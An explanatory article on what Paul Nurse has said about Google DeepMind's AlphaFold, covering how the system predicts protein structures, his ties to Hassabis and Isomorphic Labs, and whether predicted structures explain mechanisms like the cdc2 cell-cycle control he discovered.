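# Paul Nurse on AlphaFold and what AI can and cannot do for biology

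## Who is Paul Nurse, and what does AlphaFold do?

Sir Paul Nurse (born 1949) is a British geneticist and cell biologist who shared the 2001 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine with Leland Hartwell and Tim Hunt for helping to work out how cells control their division. In fission yeast, a single-celled fungus, Nurse discovered cdc2, a gene that plays a key part in this control, and in 1987 he isolated the human version. The gene carries the instructions for a cyclin-dependent kinase (CDK), an enzyme that moves the cell from one stage of its cycle to the next by attaching phosphate groups to other proteins. The amount of CDK in a cell stays constant, but its activity rises and falls because it depends on cyclins, a family of proteins that Hunt discovered and that the cell makes and destroys in every round of division. The Nobel Assembly (2001) compared CDK to an engine and the cyclins to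 a gear box. Yeasts, plants and animals, including people, use much the same machinery.

Nurse has also run the charity Cancer Research UK and New York's Rockefeller University, and from 2011 to 2025 he was the founding director of the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical research institute in London. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, first elected him President in 2010, for five years. It elected him again in October 2024, with 90% of voters in favour (Royal Society, 2024), and his second five-year term began on 1 December 2025. The Pasteur Foundation UK, a charity on whose board he sits, notes that nobody had served twice since the nineteenth century. Since 2021 he has commented publicly a handful of times on AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's family of AI systems that predict the three-dimensional shape of proteins.

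### Proteins and their shapes

Proteins carry out most of a cell's functions. The enzymes that drive its chemical reactions are proteins, and so are antibodies, many hormones and the material of muscle and feathers. Each protein starts as a string of a few dozen to several thousand amino acids, smaller molecules that come in 20 common kinds. The order of the amino acids is the protein's sequence, which the cell takes from its DNA. The string then folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. An enzyme, for example, works on a molecule that fits a pocket in its surface, and a change in the pocket can stop it working.

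The American chemist Christian Anfinsen found that an unfolded protein folded up again into exactly the same shape every time. In 1961 he concluded that the sequence alone determines the shape. If he was right, it should be possible to compute the shape from the sequence, but for about fifty years nobody could do this well. In 1969 another American, Cyrus Levinthal, pointed out that trying every possible shape was hopeless. *They have revealed proteins' secrets through computing and artificial intelligence* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2024) gives his argument: a protein of just 100 amino acids could in theory take at least 10⁴⁷ shapes, and a random search through them would last longer than the age of the universe, yet in a cell the protein folds in milliseconds.

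So researchers measured shapes instead, mostly by X-ray crystallography. They get a protein to form a regular crystal, then work out where its atoms are from how the crystal scatters X-rays. This can take years. *Folding Into Greatness* (Mihai, 2025) describes a lecture by John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold 2 with DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Jumper recalled a paper that mentioned a year's wait before any crystals appeared. After six decades of such work, researchers had measured about 200,000 structures, while more than 200 million protein sequences were known.

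### AlphaFold 2, step by step

AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version, earned Hassabis and Jumper their share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works.

The user supplies an amino-acid sequence, written as a string of letters. The program searches large databases, one of which covers some 2.2 billion sequences, for related sequences, often versions of the same protein in other species. It lines them up in a table called a "multiple sequence alignment", with one related sequence per row and one position along the string per column. If a related protein already has a measured structure, the program can use that too, but doesn't need it.

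The alignment is useful because of the way proteins evolve. Suppose positions 20 and 85 are far apart along the string but touch in the folded protein, where a positive charge on one attracts a negative charge on the other. A mutation that reverses the charge at position 20 will weaken the protein unless position 85 changes too. Across many species, the two columns therefore tend to change together, so finding columns that do this is a hint that their positions touch.

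Biologists had this idea in the 1990s, but it gave poor results for some twenty years. One reason, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Computational Protein Design and Protein Structure Prediction* (2024), is that correlations can be indirect. If A touches B and B touches C, then A and C will also vary together even if they never touch. Around 2016, results improved suddenly because of machine learning and better statistics for telling direct links from indirect ones.

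AlphaFold 2 feeds the alignment into a neural network, a program whose internal settings come from training on examples rather than from hand-written rules. A part of the network called the Evoformer refines the hints. It keeps two tables. One is the alignment, and the other is a grid with an entry for every pair of positions, which holds the network's current estimate of how the two sit relative to each other. The tables pass through 48 blocks of computation. In each block, the alignment updates the grid, and the grid affects which parts of the alignment get the most weight.

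Geometry comes in here as well. Any three positions i, j and k in a real object form a triangle, so the distances between them must satisfy

d(i, k) ≤ d(i, j) + d(j, k).

If amino acid i is close to j and j is close to k, then i cannot be far from k. Independent guesses about each pair could easily break this rule, and no three-dimensional shape would then fit them. AlphaFold's Evoformer therefore updates each pair using the other two sides of the triangles it belongs to.

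The next part of the network, the structure module, turns the grid into positions in space. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece. All the pieces start at the same point, facing the same way, and the module shifts and rotates them over several rounds to form the protein's backbone. For most of this process, neighbouring pieces don't have to join up properly, which lets the module adjust every part of the protein at once. It also works out the angles of the side chains, the parts that differ from one amino acid to another. The module outputs three-dimensional coordinates for every atom except the hydrogens. The network then uses its own output as input and repeats the process, three times in the standard setting.

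Jumper and colleagues also read off a structure after each of the 48 blocks in each of the four passes, 192 in all. For one protein, LmrP, the network had the final shape within the first few layers. For ORF8, a small protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, it kept rearranging the pieces through nearly all its layers. These structures show the network's estimate improving, and nothing in the method requires a real protein to pass through the same stages as it folds.

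AlphaFold gives each position a confidence score, the pLDDT, from 0 to 100, along with its coordinates. The score estimates how well the predicted structure around that position will match a laboratory measurement. In a test on 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data, a chain's average score tracked its true accuracy fairly well (a correlation of 0.76). Biologists can therefore use the scores to decide which parts of a prediction to rely on. Predicting the structure of a protein with 384 amino acids takes about a minute on a single graphics processor, not counting the database search.

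The paper reports two weaknesses. AlphaFold's accuracy drops substantially when the search finds fewer than about 30 related sequences, because it then has little evolutionary evidence to use. It is also much weaker on proteins whose shape depends mainly on contact with other, different proteins.

### What DeepMind trained it on

The training examples came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where researchers deposit the structures they have measured. DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) put the number at about 170,000. During training, the network repeatedly predicted a structure, a formula measured how far the predicted atoms lay from the measured ones, and an automatic procedure adjusted the network's settings to reduce the error. Training ran for around ten million samples and took about eleven days.

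DeepMind then used an early version of the network to predict structures for some 356,000 sequences, and trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of real structures and the more confident predictions. This raised the accuracy considerably, though Jumper and colleagues report that the network reaches high accuracy when trained on the Protein Data Bank alone. Both approaches relied on decades of wet-lab work, which uses living material and chemicals rather than computation.

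### The CASP contest

The evidence that AlphaFold 2 worked came from CASP, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction, a contest that DeepMind did not run. John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded it in 1994. Every two years the organisers give out the sequences of around 100 proteins whose structures laboratories have just measured or are still measuring, but have not published. Teams send in predictions, and independent scientists compare them with the laboratory results. The secrecy matters because, according to Jumper's lecture, researchers before CASP had tested their methods on structures they already knew, and some had wrongly convinced themselves that the problem was solved.

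The main score is the global distance test, or GDT, which runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the prediction over the measured structure as closely as they can and count the percentage of amino acids that fall within a set distance of their measured positions. They repeat this for several distances, typically between 1 and 8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and average the percentages. A prediction that scores about 90 is considered as accurate as an experiment, since experiments have errors too.

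Up to 2016, the best teams averaged below 40 on the hardest proteins. The first AlphaFold reached about 60 in 2018. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 87.0 on the hardest group and 92.4 across all the targets. Its median error along the backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. CASP's statement, *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could 'revolutionise' medical research* (2020), was a little more reserved than the headlines that followed. AlphaFold 2 had matched laboratory accuracy on about two-thirds of the proteins, and one of the organisers called the problem "largely solved for single proteins". Predicting the structures of groups of proteins that work together was still an unsolved problem.

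### The database and the later versions

On 22 July 2021 DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), part of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, opened a free database of AlphaFold predictions. It held about 350,000 structures, according to EMBL-EBI's *DeepMind and EMBL release the most complete database of predicted 3D structures* (2021), and covered nearly all human proteins and those of 20 other organisms, including the mouse, the fruit fly and the malaria parasite. Laboratory measurements at that time covered 17% of the amino-acid positions in human proteins, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021). A year later the database covered nearly every protein that biologists had catalogued, about 200 million. An update in October 2025 brought the total to 241,070,489, according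 to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes*. In March 2026 its maintainers added 1.7 million predictions of protein pairs, each made up of two copies of the same protein.

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024 and the latest version to carry the name, predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA, RNA, ions and potential drugs. Like many AI image generators, it uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step, here into a structure. Randolph reported in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* in August 2026 that DeepMind had dissolved the dedicated team. The database and the public prediction server remain open.

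Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that DeepMind launched and Hassabis also runs, continues this work. It introduced its system, IsoDDE, in February 2026. The company reports that IsoDDE is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at predicting the structure of a protein with a drug-like molecule attached, in the hardest test cases, which are those least like the training data. IsoDDE also predicts how tightly a molecule will bind and, from a protein's sequence alone, finds pockets where a drug might fit. It is proprietary, so outside biologists cannot use it as they use the AlphaFold database. In November 2026 the company was still preparing its first drug candidates for clinical trials.

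### Prediction and mechanism

Structure prediction means computing a protein's shape from its amino-acid sequence instead of measuring it in the laboratory. Mechanistic understanding, by contrast, means knowing which parts of a system act on which others, and in what order, so that one can explain why the system behaves as it does and what would happen if a part were changed. Nurse won his Nobel Prize for work that provided this second kind of knowledge. CDK is inactive until cyclin binds to it. It then attaches phosphates to other proteins, and the cell moves on to its next stage.

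A person can make good predictions without knowing the mechanism behind them. After a few winters with an old car, a driver may know that it will not start on mornings below minus five. She is nearly always right, but she has never looked under the bonnet and could not say whether a new battery would fix the problem.

When it comes to how proteins fold, AlphaFold 2 leaves biologists roughly in the position of someone who can drive a car without knowing how the engine works. It predicts a protein's finished shape directly from its sequence, and its makers gave up trying to simulate the folding in between. The drug researcher Derek Lowe, quoted in The Hindu's *Tools to design proteins, predict structure win 2024 chemistry Nobel* (2024), said that if the problem had been a divine exercise to make us learn molecular interactions from first principles, "we cheated". The car comparison is imperfect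 because a protein's shape is itself part of the mechanism, and Jumper and colleagues present predicted structures as helping towards a mechanistic account of what proteins do.

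## What has Nurse said in praise of AlphaFold and its Nobel Prize?

Nurse's known praise of AlphaFold consists of one sentence in a July 2021 press release and a short remark on stage in May 2026. Between the two, he spoke at a conference that Google DeepMind helped run and became an adviser to Isomorphic Labs.

### July 2021: the database

When DeepMind and EMBL-EBI opened the AlphaFold database, EMBL-EBI's announcement ended with comments from four senior scientists, including Nurse. He was then director of the Crick and chaired the Science Advisory Committee of EMBL, EMBL-EBI's parent body. He said that because the database was free and open, scientists would be able to draw on collective knowledge and make discoveries faster, "ushering in a new era for AI-enabled biology".

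Nurse was praising an open database and what biologists might do with it. He did not comment on the predictions' accuracy or on whether DeepMind had solved the folding problem, but Venki Ramakrishnan, a structural biologist and former President of the Royal Society, called the work "a stunning advance on the protein-folding problem". Ewan Birney, the director of EMBL-EBI, expected the database to be one of the most important datasets since the mapping of the human genome.

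It is hard to know how much of the wording was Nurse's own. Near the top of the same announcement, EMBL-EBI wrote that the data could "herald a new era for AI-enabled biology", which is almost exactly his phrase. Press offices often draft comments for people to approve, and that may have happened here, though Nurse did put his name to the comment.

His sentence was also a forecast. The examples in the announcement were mostly of work in progress. A team at the University of Colorado Boulder was using predictions to study antibiotic resistance, and the Centre for Enzyme Innovation was trying to engineer faster enzymes for recycling plastic. Biologists did take up the free resource. Google DeepMind reported more than 2 million users in *Demis Hassabis & John Jumper awarded Nobel Prize in Chemistry* (2024), and by May 2026 Hassabis was citing over 3 million, in 190 countries. These are the company's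 own counts, and they don't measure how much faster anyone discovered anything.

### October 2024: the chemistry prize

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences announced the Nobel Prize in Chemistry on 9 October 2024. Half went to the American biochemist David Baker "for computational protein design". Hassabis and Jumper split the other half equally "for protein structure prediction". Baker works on the reverse of AlphaFold's problem. He starts with the shape he wants and looks for an amino acid sequence that will fold into it, which can produce proteins that do not exist in nature.

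There is no known published comment by Nurse on the prize. The congratulations in the Royal Society's *Sir Demis Hassabis CBE FREng FRS awarded Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024* (2024) came from Sir Adrian Smith, then its President. The Science Media Centre, a London press office for science, collected comments from eight people for journalists in *expert reaction to the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry* (2024), and Nurse was not among them.

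### November 2024: the AI for Science Forum

About six weeks after the announcement, Google DeepMind and the Royal Society held the AI for Science Forum, a conference for scientists, policymakers and business leaders. Nurse took part in two sessions.

The first was a panel on collaboration. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief operating officer, chaired it. Nurse's fellow speakers were Dame Angela McLean, the British government's Chief Scientific Adviser, and Ilan Gur, who ran the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Suze Kundu, who attended, reports in *Deep minds* that Nurse stressed the need to mix disciplines if science is to produce new ideas. She adds that all the panellists thought public engagement would help people to trust AI.

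At the end of the day, Nurse joined Hassabis, Jumper (then at Google DeepMind) and Jennifer Doudna, who won the 2020 chemistry prize for helping to invent the gene-editing method CRISPR. A podcast episode followed on 21 November and, according to Metacast's *AI for Science with Sir Paul Nurse, Demis Hassabis, Jennifer Doudna* (2024), includes a session in which Nurse, Doudna and Jumper answered audience questions about the future of AI in science. Kundu's account of the closing discussion is mostly about the gap between experts and the public. Nurse called for a deliberate public dialogue on AI, and Kundu concluded from this that scientists should address people's fears and misconceptions before they become fixed.

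Kundu reports no remark by Nurse on AlphaFold or the prize, even though he shared the stage with two of the new laureates. Her article covers a whole conference in a few paragraphs, so he may well have congratulated them without her mentioning it. The remarks she does report are about how scientists should work together and talk to the public, and would apply to most new technologies.

### May 2026: "amazing"

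Nurse was more specific on 26 May 2026, at a public discussion at the Royal Society in London, where he had been President for six months. The Society's *The Future of Science with AI* (2026) lists the event as a Nobel Prize Dialogue, one of a series run by Nobel Prize Outreach. Adam Smith of Nobel Prize Outreach chaired the discussion. The speakers were Nurse, Hassabis and Alison Noble, an Oxford biomedical engineer who had led the Society's 2024 report on AI in science.

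Hassabis spoke first, about what he calls "science at digital speed". He said AlphaFold could predict the structure of an average protein in a few seconds, and the results reached laboratories as soon as they were in the database. By contrast, he thought a new laboratory method like CRISPR might take ten years to become standard.

Nurse then described how AI had helped him as a wet-lab scientist. Machine learning had cut the time his laboratory takes to analyse images from days to minutes. Large language models, AI systems trained on text, could start a literature survey, though he found the results boring. He called AlphaFold "amazing" because it let the laboratory test hypotheses quickly. He immediately added that he next wanted AI that helps at every stage of research and can combine different kinds of biological data.

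These words come from an online transcript, *AI and science with Demis Hassabis* (2026), which condenses the conversation, so Nurse's exact words may have been longer. The transcript also sometimes confuses the people involved. It labels Noble "Narrator" for much of the conversation, and the summary at the top names Hassabis as chair of the report that Noble chaired. The attribution of the AlphaFold remark is more reliable than most, because the speaker has just called himself a "wet scientist" and is describing his own laboratory, which fits Nurse but neither of the other speakers.

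Nurse gave a before-and-after comparison for image analysis but not for AlphaFold. He also didn't name a protein or an experiment in the transcript. An invented example from fission yeast shows the kind of thing he could have had in mind.

### How a predicted shape speeds up a test

Suppose a laboratory finds that yeast cells without a certain protein, P, divide too early, while they are still small. The biologists suspect that P normally delays division by attaching to and blocking CDK, the enzyme that triggers division. If they are right, damaging only the part of P that touches CDK should also make the cells divide early.

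To test this, they have to know which part of P that is. They could try to crystallise P and CDK together and measure the structure, which might take years and might never work. Or they could change P's amino acids one at a time, making a new yeast strain for each change. If P has 300 amino acids, that means up to 300 strains, and many of the results would be misleading. For example, a change deep inside P can make the whole protein unfold. Those cells would also divide early, but that wouldn't show where P touches CDK.

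With AlphaFold, the biologists can look P up in the database, check the confidence scores and see straight away which amino acids are on its surface. Then they use AlphaFold 3 to predict the structure of P and CDK together. Suppose it predicts that six of P's amino acids lie against CDK. The biologists make six strains, each with one of these amino acids changed, and a seventh with a similar change on the opposite side of P.

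If the hypothesis is right, at least some of the six strains should divide early and the seventh should divide at the normal size. The seventh strain is there to rule out that just any change to P's surface makes cells divide early. The biologists can also extract the altered proteins and check in a test tube whether they still stick to CDK. They have made seven strains instead of 300, and the results are much easier to interpret.

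They still need to test the prediction in yeast. If all seven strains divide at the normal size, P may not work by blocking CDK, AlphaFold may have wrongly predicted how the two proteins fit together, or breaking the contact may take more than one change. The prediction saves time because they can use it to choose which experiments to do first. It would save much less if AlphaFold had low confidence in the part of P that mattered.

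Other biologists describe the same benefit. Rivka Isaacson, a biophysicist at King's College London, told the Science Media Centre in 2024 that researchers could now "skip ahead" to questions about how proteins work and move. Martyn Winn, a computational biologist at a British research council, said that because predicted structures were so easy to get, scientists could ask more sophisticated questions about what proteins do in living organisms.

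### Nurse's ties to Hassabis and Isomorphic Labs

Nurse has known Hassabis for about thirty years. According to the *AI and science with Demis Hassabis* transcript, they first spoke when Hassabis was an undergraduate at Cambridge or had just left. They discussed a PhD, but Hassabis wanted to start a computer games company. On stage in 2026, Hassabis called Nurse "my mentor in biology". He seems to have said much the same on Lex Fridman's podcast in July 2025. StationLM's summary of that interview, *Lex Fridman Podcast*, lists Nurse as his mentor and as a collaborator on a virtual cell, a computer model meant to predict how a whole living cell behaves.

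Their institutions have also worked together. The Crick chose Hassabis to give the first lecture in its fifth-anniversary series in February 2022, according to Imperial College London, one of the institute's university partners. That July, *The Francis Crick Institute and DeepMind join forces to apply machine learning* (Denyer, 2022) announced that DeepMind would set up a laboratory inside the Crick to work on subjects such as protein design and genomics. Nurse, as director, welcomed the company, and The Decoder's *AI for biomedicine* quotes him on the aim to "tackle important biological and biomedical questions". By January 2023 the laboratory was recruiting, with a job notice from Isabel Moraes offering a one-year post for a scientist to design and carry out experiments with DeepMind's computational teams.

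Nurse's most relevant tie is to Isomorphic Labs, Hassabis's drug-discovery company. On 9 January 2023 it named him to its first scientific advisory board, alongside fellow Nobel laureates Doudna, Ramakrishnan and the chemist David MacMillan (Isomorphic Labs, 2023). They advise the company on science, strategy and bioethics. The announcement gives no details of pay or shares. All four people in the closing discussion at the November 2024 forum therefore had ties to Hassabis's companies. He and Jumper worked at Google DeepMind, and Nurse and Doudna advised Isomorphic Labs.

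Shortly before Nurse talked about AlphaFold in May 2026, the chair mentioned that Nurse was an adviser to Isomorphic Labs, so the audience could take that into account.

Nurse has an interest in praising AlphaFold. He advises Isomorphic Labs, whose founder is an old friend, and the company benefits from such praise because it presents itself as building on AlphaFold's success. Others, such as the CASP assessors, can offer an independent verdict.

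But having a stake in a subject doesn't make a person wrong or insincere about it. Nurse made his 2021 comment almost eighteen months before he joined the advisory board, so that appointment can't explain it, though the friendship and his position at EMBL might have influenced him. His 2026 remark was about a free tool that his own laboratory uses, so he is in a good position to know whether it helps. Isaacson and Winn made similar points and declared no interests to the Science Media Centre, although Isaacson had been given early access to AlphaFold 3. Nurse also criticised large language models, which Google makes too, telling the audience with Hassabis sitting next to him that they were not creative.

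## What does a predicted structure leave unexplained?

After talking about AlphaFold at the May 2026 discussion, Nurse described the ultimate objective as understanding life, starting with the cell, according to *AI and science with Demis Hassabis*. He doesn't define "understanding" in the transcript, but he has written about it since at least 2008, and he means much more by it than knowing the shapes of a cell's proteins.

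### What Nurse means by understanding

In his 2008 *Nature* essay "Life, Logic and Information", Nurse argued that biologists had identified many of the cell's molecules but still could not explain how a cell keeps itself stable, organises itself or reproduces. He wanted them to describe the chemistry and then translate it into logic circuits, which show how the cell manages information. One such circuit is a feedback loop. For example, when a cell has plenty of a nutrient, the nutrient may switch off the enzyme that makes it. To understand the loop, a biologist has to know what the nutrient does to the enzyme, as well as what the two molecules are.

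Nurse made a similar point to the journalist Suzan Mazur in 2009. He told her that biologists often draw maps of which molecules touch which, but that some molecules do nothing when they touch and others change. He thought biology might need a new mathematics, or a different sort of language, to express this.

In *More of me in Spanish, and information again*, the philosopher John Wilkins (2008) objected to treating biology as information technology. The lac operon, a group of bacterial genes that turns on when milk sugar is available, is not really an electronic switch, and a circuit diagram can leave out how strongly the molecules interact. Nurse did want biologists to start from the chemistry, so the objection is mainly about what they lose when they translate it into a circuit diagram.

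His book *What Is Life?* (2020) presents five ideas: the cell, the gene, evolution by natural selection, life as chemistry and life as information. Neither the book nor the 2008 essay could have considered AlphaFold 2, since both came out before its results at CASP in late 2020.

His next essay in *Nature*, *Biology must generate ideas as well as data* (2021), doesn't mention AlphaFold, though it came out eight weeks after he had welcomed the AlphaFold database. Nurse complained of research talks that overwhelmed him with data without saying which hypothesis the speaker was testing. He called description and data collection "necessary but insufficient", and thought it would have been a pity if Darwin had stopped thinking after measuring the beaks of finches. He mentioned machine learning once, in a list of things that would help biologists get from data to knowledge that also includes modelling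 how molecules interact over time. He added that writing down the equations can help even if nobody solves them, because it makes the modeller more rigorous.

In an interview for Research Features' *What is life?* (2023), Nurse said that understanding life requires understanding how cells manage information. He added that biologists were beginning to combine AI and machine learning with chemistry and physics to reach that understanding.

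Nurse mentions machine learning in the 2021 essay and the 2023 interview, both times as an aid to understanding. There is no known text in which he contrasts prediction with mechanism or says that AlphaFold fails to explain something. He has not applied his general arguments to AlphaFold himself, but a reader can, and Nurse's own research is a good case to try them on.

### The example of cdc2

Fission yeast cells are rods that grow longer and then divide in the middle, normally at about the same length each time. In Edinburgh in the 1970s, Nurse found mutants that divided at about half the usual size. He named the gene responsible *wee1*, after the Scots word for small. Many kinds of damage can delay cell division, but a cell that divides too early has probably lost something that was holding it back, so Nurse had reason to think *wee1* normally delays division.

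If Nurse had been able to look up the Wee1 protein in the AlphaFold database, he would have seen the typical shape of a kinase, the same type of enzyme as CDK. That would have been a valuable clue, but he could not have inferred from it that Wee1 delays division or that cells without it are small, which he learned by looking at the cells.

Other mutants kept growing longer without dividing. Some had a fault in a gene called *cdc25*, and others in *cdc2*. When the biologists gave cells extra *cdc25*, the cells divided early, so this gene seemed to promote division. Most faults in *cdc2* stopped cells from dividing, but one made them divide early, at the size of the *wee1* mutants. Since changes to *cdc2* could either block division or make it happen early, the gene was probably close to the centre of the control system.

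The biologists then combined the faults. Cells without working *cdc25* could not divide unless they also lacked *wee1*. This suggested that Cdc25's main job was to counteract Wee1. AlphaFold 3 might predict how each of these proteins fits against the cdc2 protein, the yeast's CDK. A biologist could guess from this that all three work together, but would still need the mutants to find out which protein opposes which.

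Many of these mutants were also temperature-sensitive. They divided normally at 25 °C but stopped dividing at about 36 °C, so the biologists could grow them first and study the fault afterwards. AlphaFold takes the mutant sequence as input but not the temperature, so it cannot predict that the protein will work at 25 °C and fail at 36 °C.

In 1989 Kathleen Gould and Nurse found the connection between the three proteins. While a cell is growing, its cdc2 protein carries a phosphate on its fifteenth amino acid, a tyrosine, and the phosphate holds back division. When Gould and Nurse replaced the tyrosine with phenylalanine, which has nearly the same shape but nowhere to attach the phosphate, the cells divided early. Later work showed that Wee1 puts the phosphate on and Cdc25 takes it off.

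A predicted structure helps show how an extra phosphate on tyrosine 15 could interfere with CDK. Tyrosine 15 lies beside the pocket that holds ATP, the molecule from which CDK takes the phosphates it passes on. AlphaFold 3 can also predict the protein's structure with the phosphate attached, but the user has to specify that it is there. The cell contains both forms, and it divides when the balance between them changes.

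It's possible to follow Nurse's advice and write this down. Let *p* be the fraction of the cdc2 protein that carries the phosphate, and let *W* and *C* be the activities of Wee1 and Cdc25. Suppose Wee1 adds phosphates at a rate *W*(1 − *p*) and Cdc25 removes them at a rate *Cp*. The two balance when

*W*(1 − *p*) = *Cp*, which gives *p* = *W* / (*W* + *C*).

If the two activities are equal, half of the protein carries the phosphate. If Cdc25 becomes three times as active as Wee1, only a quarter does. Without Wee1, *p* is 0 and the cell divides early, and without Cdc25, *p* is 1 and the cell never divides. If both are missing, nothing adds the phosphate, which fits the cells with both faults. Real cells also have a second enzyme that can add the phosphate. In addition, their active CDK boosts Cdc25 and weakens Wee1, which makes the change sudden.

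AlphaFold does not predict *W* or *C*, or how they change as the cell grows. Those changes link the cell's division to its size. One idea is that Cdc25 becomes more concentrated as a cell gets larger, until it overcomes Wee1. To test this, biologists have to measure both proteins in cells of different sizes.

The last step was to find out whether people have the same control. Melanie Lee and Nurse (1987) put fragments of human DNA into yeast cells whose own *cdc2* did not work, and looked for cells that could divide again. Those cells had received a human gene that could do the job of *cdc2*. Today, a biologist could see that the predicted shapes of the human and yeast proteins are very similar and guess that one could replace the other. But human cells have about 500 kinases, most of which share the same general shape and do other jobs, so the biologist would still have to test that guess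 in yeast.

Nobody had measured the structure of any CDK when Lee and Nurse did this. The first, of a human relative called CDK2, came in 1993. The biologists had worked out the order of events without a structure, but the genetics could not have shown how the enzyme turns on. Later structures explained this by showing how cyclin rearranges the enzyme when it binds.

### Do the models learn physics?

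AlphaFold could also predict a protein's shape correctly without capturing the forces that produce it. One way to check is to change the protein so that those forces are different and see whether the prediction changes as it should.

In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1, which all predict the structure of a protein together with a ligand, a smaller molecule that binds to it. The main test protein was CDK2 with ATP in its pocket. Normally, positively charged amino acids in the pocket hold the negatively charged phosphates of ATP. AlphaFold 3 placed the ATP within 0.2 ångströms of its measured position.

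Masters and colleagues then altered the 11 amino acids whose side chains touch the ATP, including the neighbour of tyrosine 15. They did this in three ways. First they changed all 11 to glycine, which has almost no side chain, so that there was little left to hold the ATP. Then they changed them all to phenylalanine, which is bulky and should fill the pocket. Finally, they replaced each with an amino acid as unlike it as possible, using the formula

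*d* = √[(Δ*p*/σ*p*)² + (Δ*v*/σ*v*)²],

where Δ*p* and Δ*v* are the differences in polarity and volume between two amino acids, and σ*p* and σ*v* are the standard deviations of those differences. A small alanine, for example, became a large tryptophan.

With glycine, all four systems left the ATP where it was. With phenylalanine, two kept it entirely inside the pocket and the others moved it somewhat, and several predictions contained physically impossible overlaps between atoms. The third change had little effect on where the systems put the ATP. Their training data had included CDK2 with ATP, so Masters and colleagues repeated the tests on the protein MEK1 with an inhibitor, a combination absent from that data. Three of the four systems again left the inhibitor almost where it had been.

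They also ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 protein–ligand pairs. When the protein was unaltered, 78% of its confident predictions put the ligand within 2 ångströms of the right place. After the changes, it still put the ligand there in 42% to 52% of cases, depending on the type of change.

Not all of these are errors. Masters and colleagues used physics-based simulations to check whether ATP would leave the altered CDK2. It stayed bound 61% of the time in the normal protein and 42% in the glycine version, so predicting that it stays in the glycine version was not unreasonable. It never stayed bound in the other two versions, so those tests are much better evidence of error. The systems also responded to some changes in the ligand. AlphaFold 3 eventually moved the ATP partly out of the pocket as the researchers added more positive charge to it.

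Masters and colleagues suggest that the failures occur because most of these systems use alignments of related sequences. After 11 changes, the database search will probably find the same relatives as before, so the network gets much the same input and makes much the same prediction.

No natural protein is likely to undergo 11 such changes at once. Nurse's mutants usually had one. In *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure*, Liu, Calabrese and O'Hern (2026) tested AlphaFold 3 on 6,967 proteins with a single change. Measured structures were available for all of these mutants, and at least five were available for each normal version. Two crystals of the same protein never match exactly, so the researchers divided the difference between mutant and normal by the usual difference between two normal crystals. The ratio was often about 1, which means that the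 mutation had no visible effect.

At the site of the mutation, the changes AlphaFold 3 predicted had a correlation of about 0.55 with the measured changes, where 1 would be perfect. For the mutations that changed the structure most, the correlation fell to about 0.2. AlphaFold 3 was therefore least reliable on the mutations most relevant to explaining why a protein has stopped working. Results were similar for 181 mutants newer than its training data.

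*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar systems on 2,600 unaltered complexes newer than their training data. The less a complex resembled the training examples, the less often the systems placed the ligand correctly. For the complexes most similar to the training examples, copying the ligand's position from the closest one worked nearly as well as AlphaFold 3.

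But the trouble was mainly with ligands, since AlphaFold 3 predicted the shape of the protein's pocket well in 92% of cases. Škrinjar and colleagues also defend AlphaFold 2, which they say learned an approximate "energy landscape" from evolutionary data. This is a kind of map of which shapes are stable, so it captures at least some of the physics, and it allowed AlphaFold 2 to predict proteins unlike any in its training set.

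Newer systems may do better with ligands too. In Isomorphic Labs' own tests, IsoDDE outperformed AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases in Škrinjar and colleagues' benchmark, but outside researchers can't run IsoDDE on the altered pockets to check whether it still places the ligand there.

*The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (Lu and Huang, 2026), a review of AI systems that design proteins, also finds that the systems have absorbed some physics from their training data, along with patterns that have nothing to do with physics. For example, the systems do worse on longer proteins, although the same forces act on proteins of any length. Lu and Huang add that the systems do not explicitly model kinetics, or how fast things happen. One team did design a protein complex to come apart faster, but had to specify by hand the strained shape it passes through. Leaving out kinetics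 is a serious gap for explaining the cell cycle, because Wee1 and Cdc25 control division through the speed at which they add and remove phosphates.

### Do AlphaFold's makers disagree with Nurse?

In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), Hassabis called biology an information processing system, much as Nurse does, and said AI was "potentially the perfect description language for biology". This sounds like an answer to Nurse's remark to Mazur about needing a different sort of language, though Hassabis may not have had it in mind. The cell has so many interacting parts that a few equations may never describe it, but a trained network might.

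Even if that is right, people might not understand the cell any better. A network that correctly predicted the size at which every yeast mutant divides would be very useful, but its internal settings would be millions of numbers. A biologist who wanted to know why *wee1* mutants are small would have to experiment on the network, much as Nurse did on yeast. That might be far quicker than experimenting on yeast, and it could lead to the same kind of explanation.

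Jumper separates predicting, controlling and understanding, and says biologists want structures because they help to explain biology. Nurse could accept both points. In the yeast example, saying which mutants will divide early is prediction, and making cells divide early by adding *cdc25* is a degree of control. Understanding also requires knowing about the phosphate.

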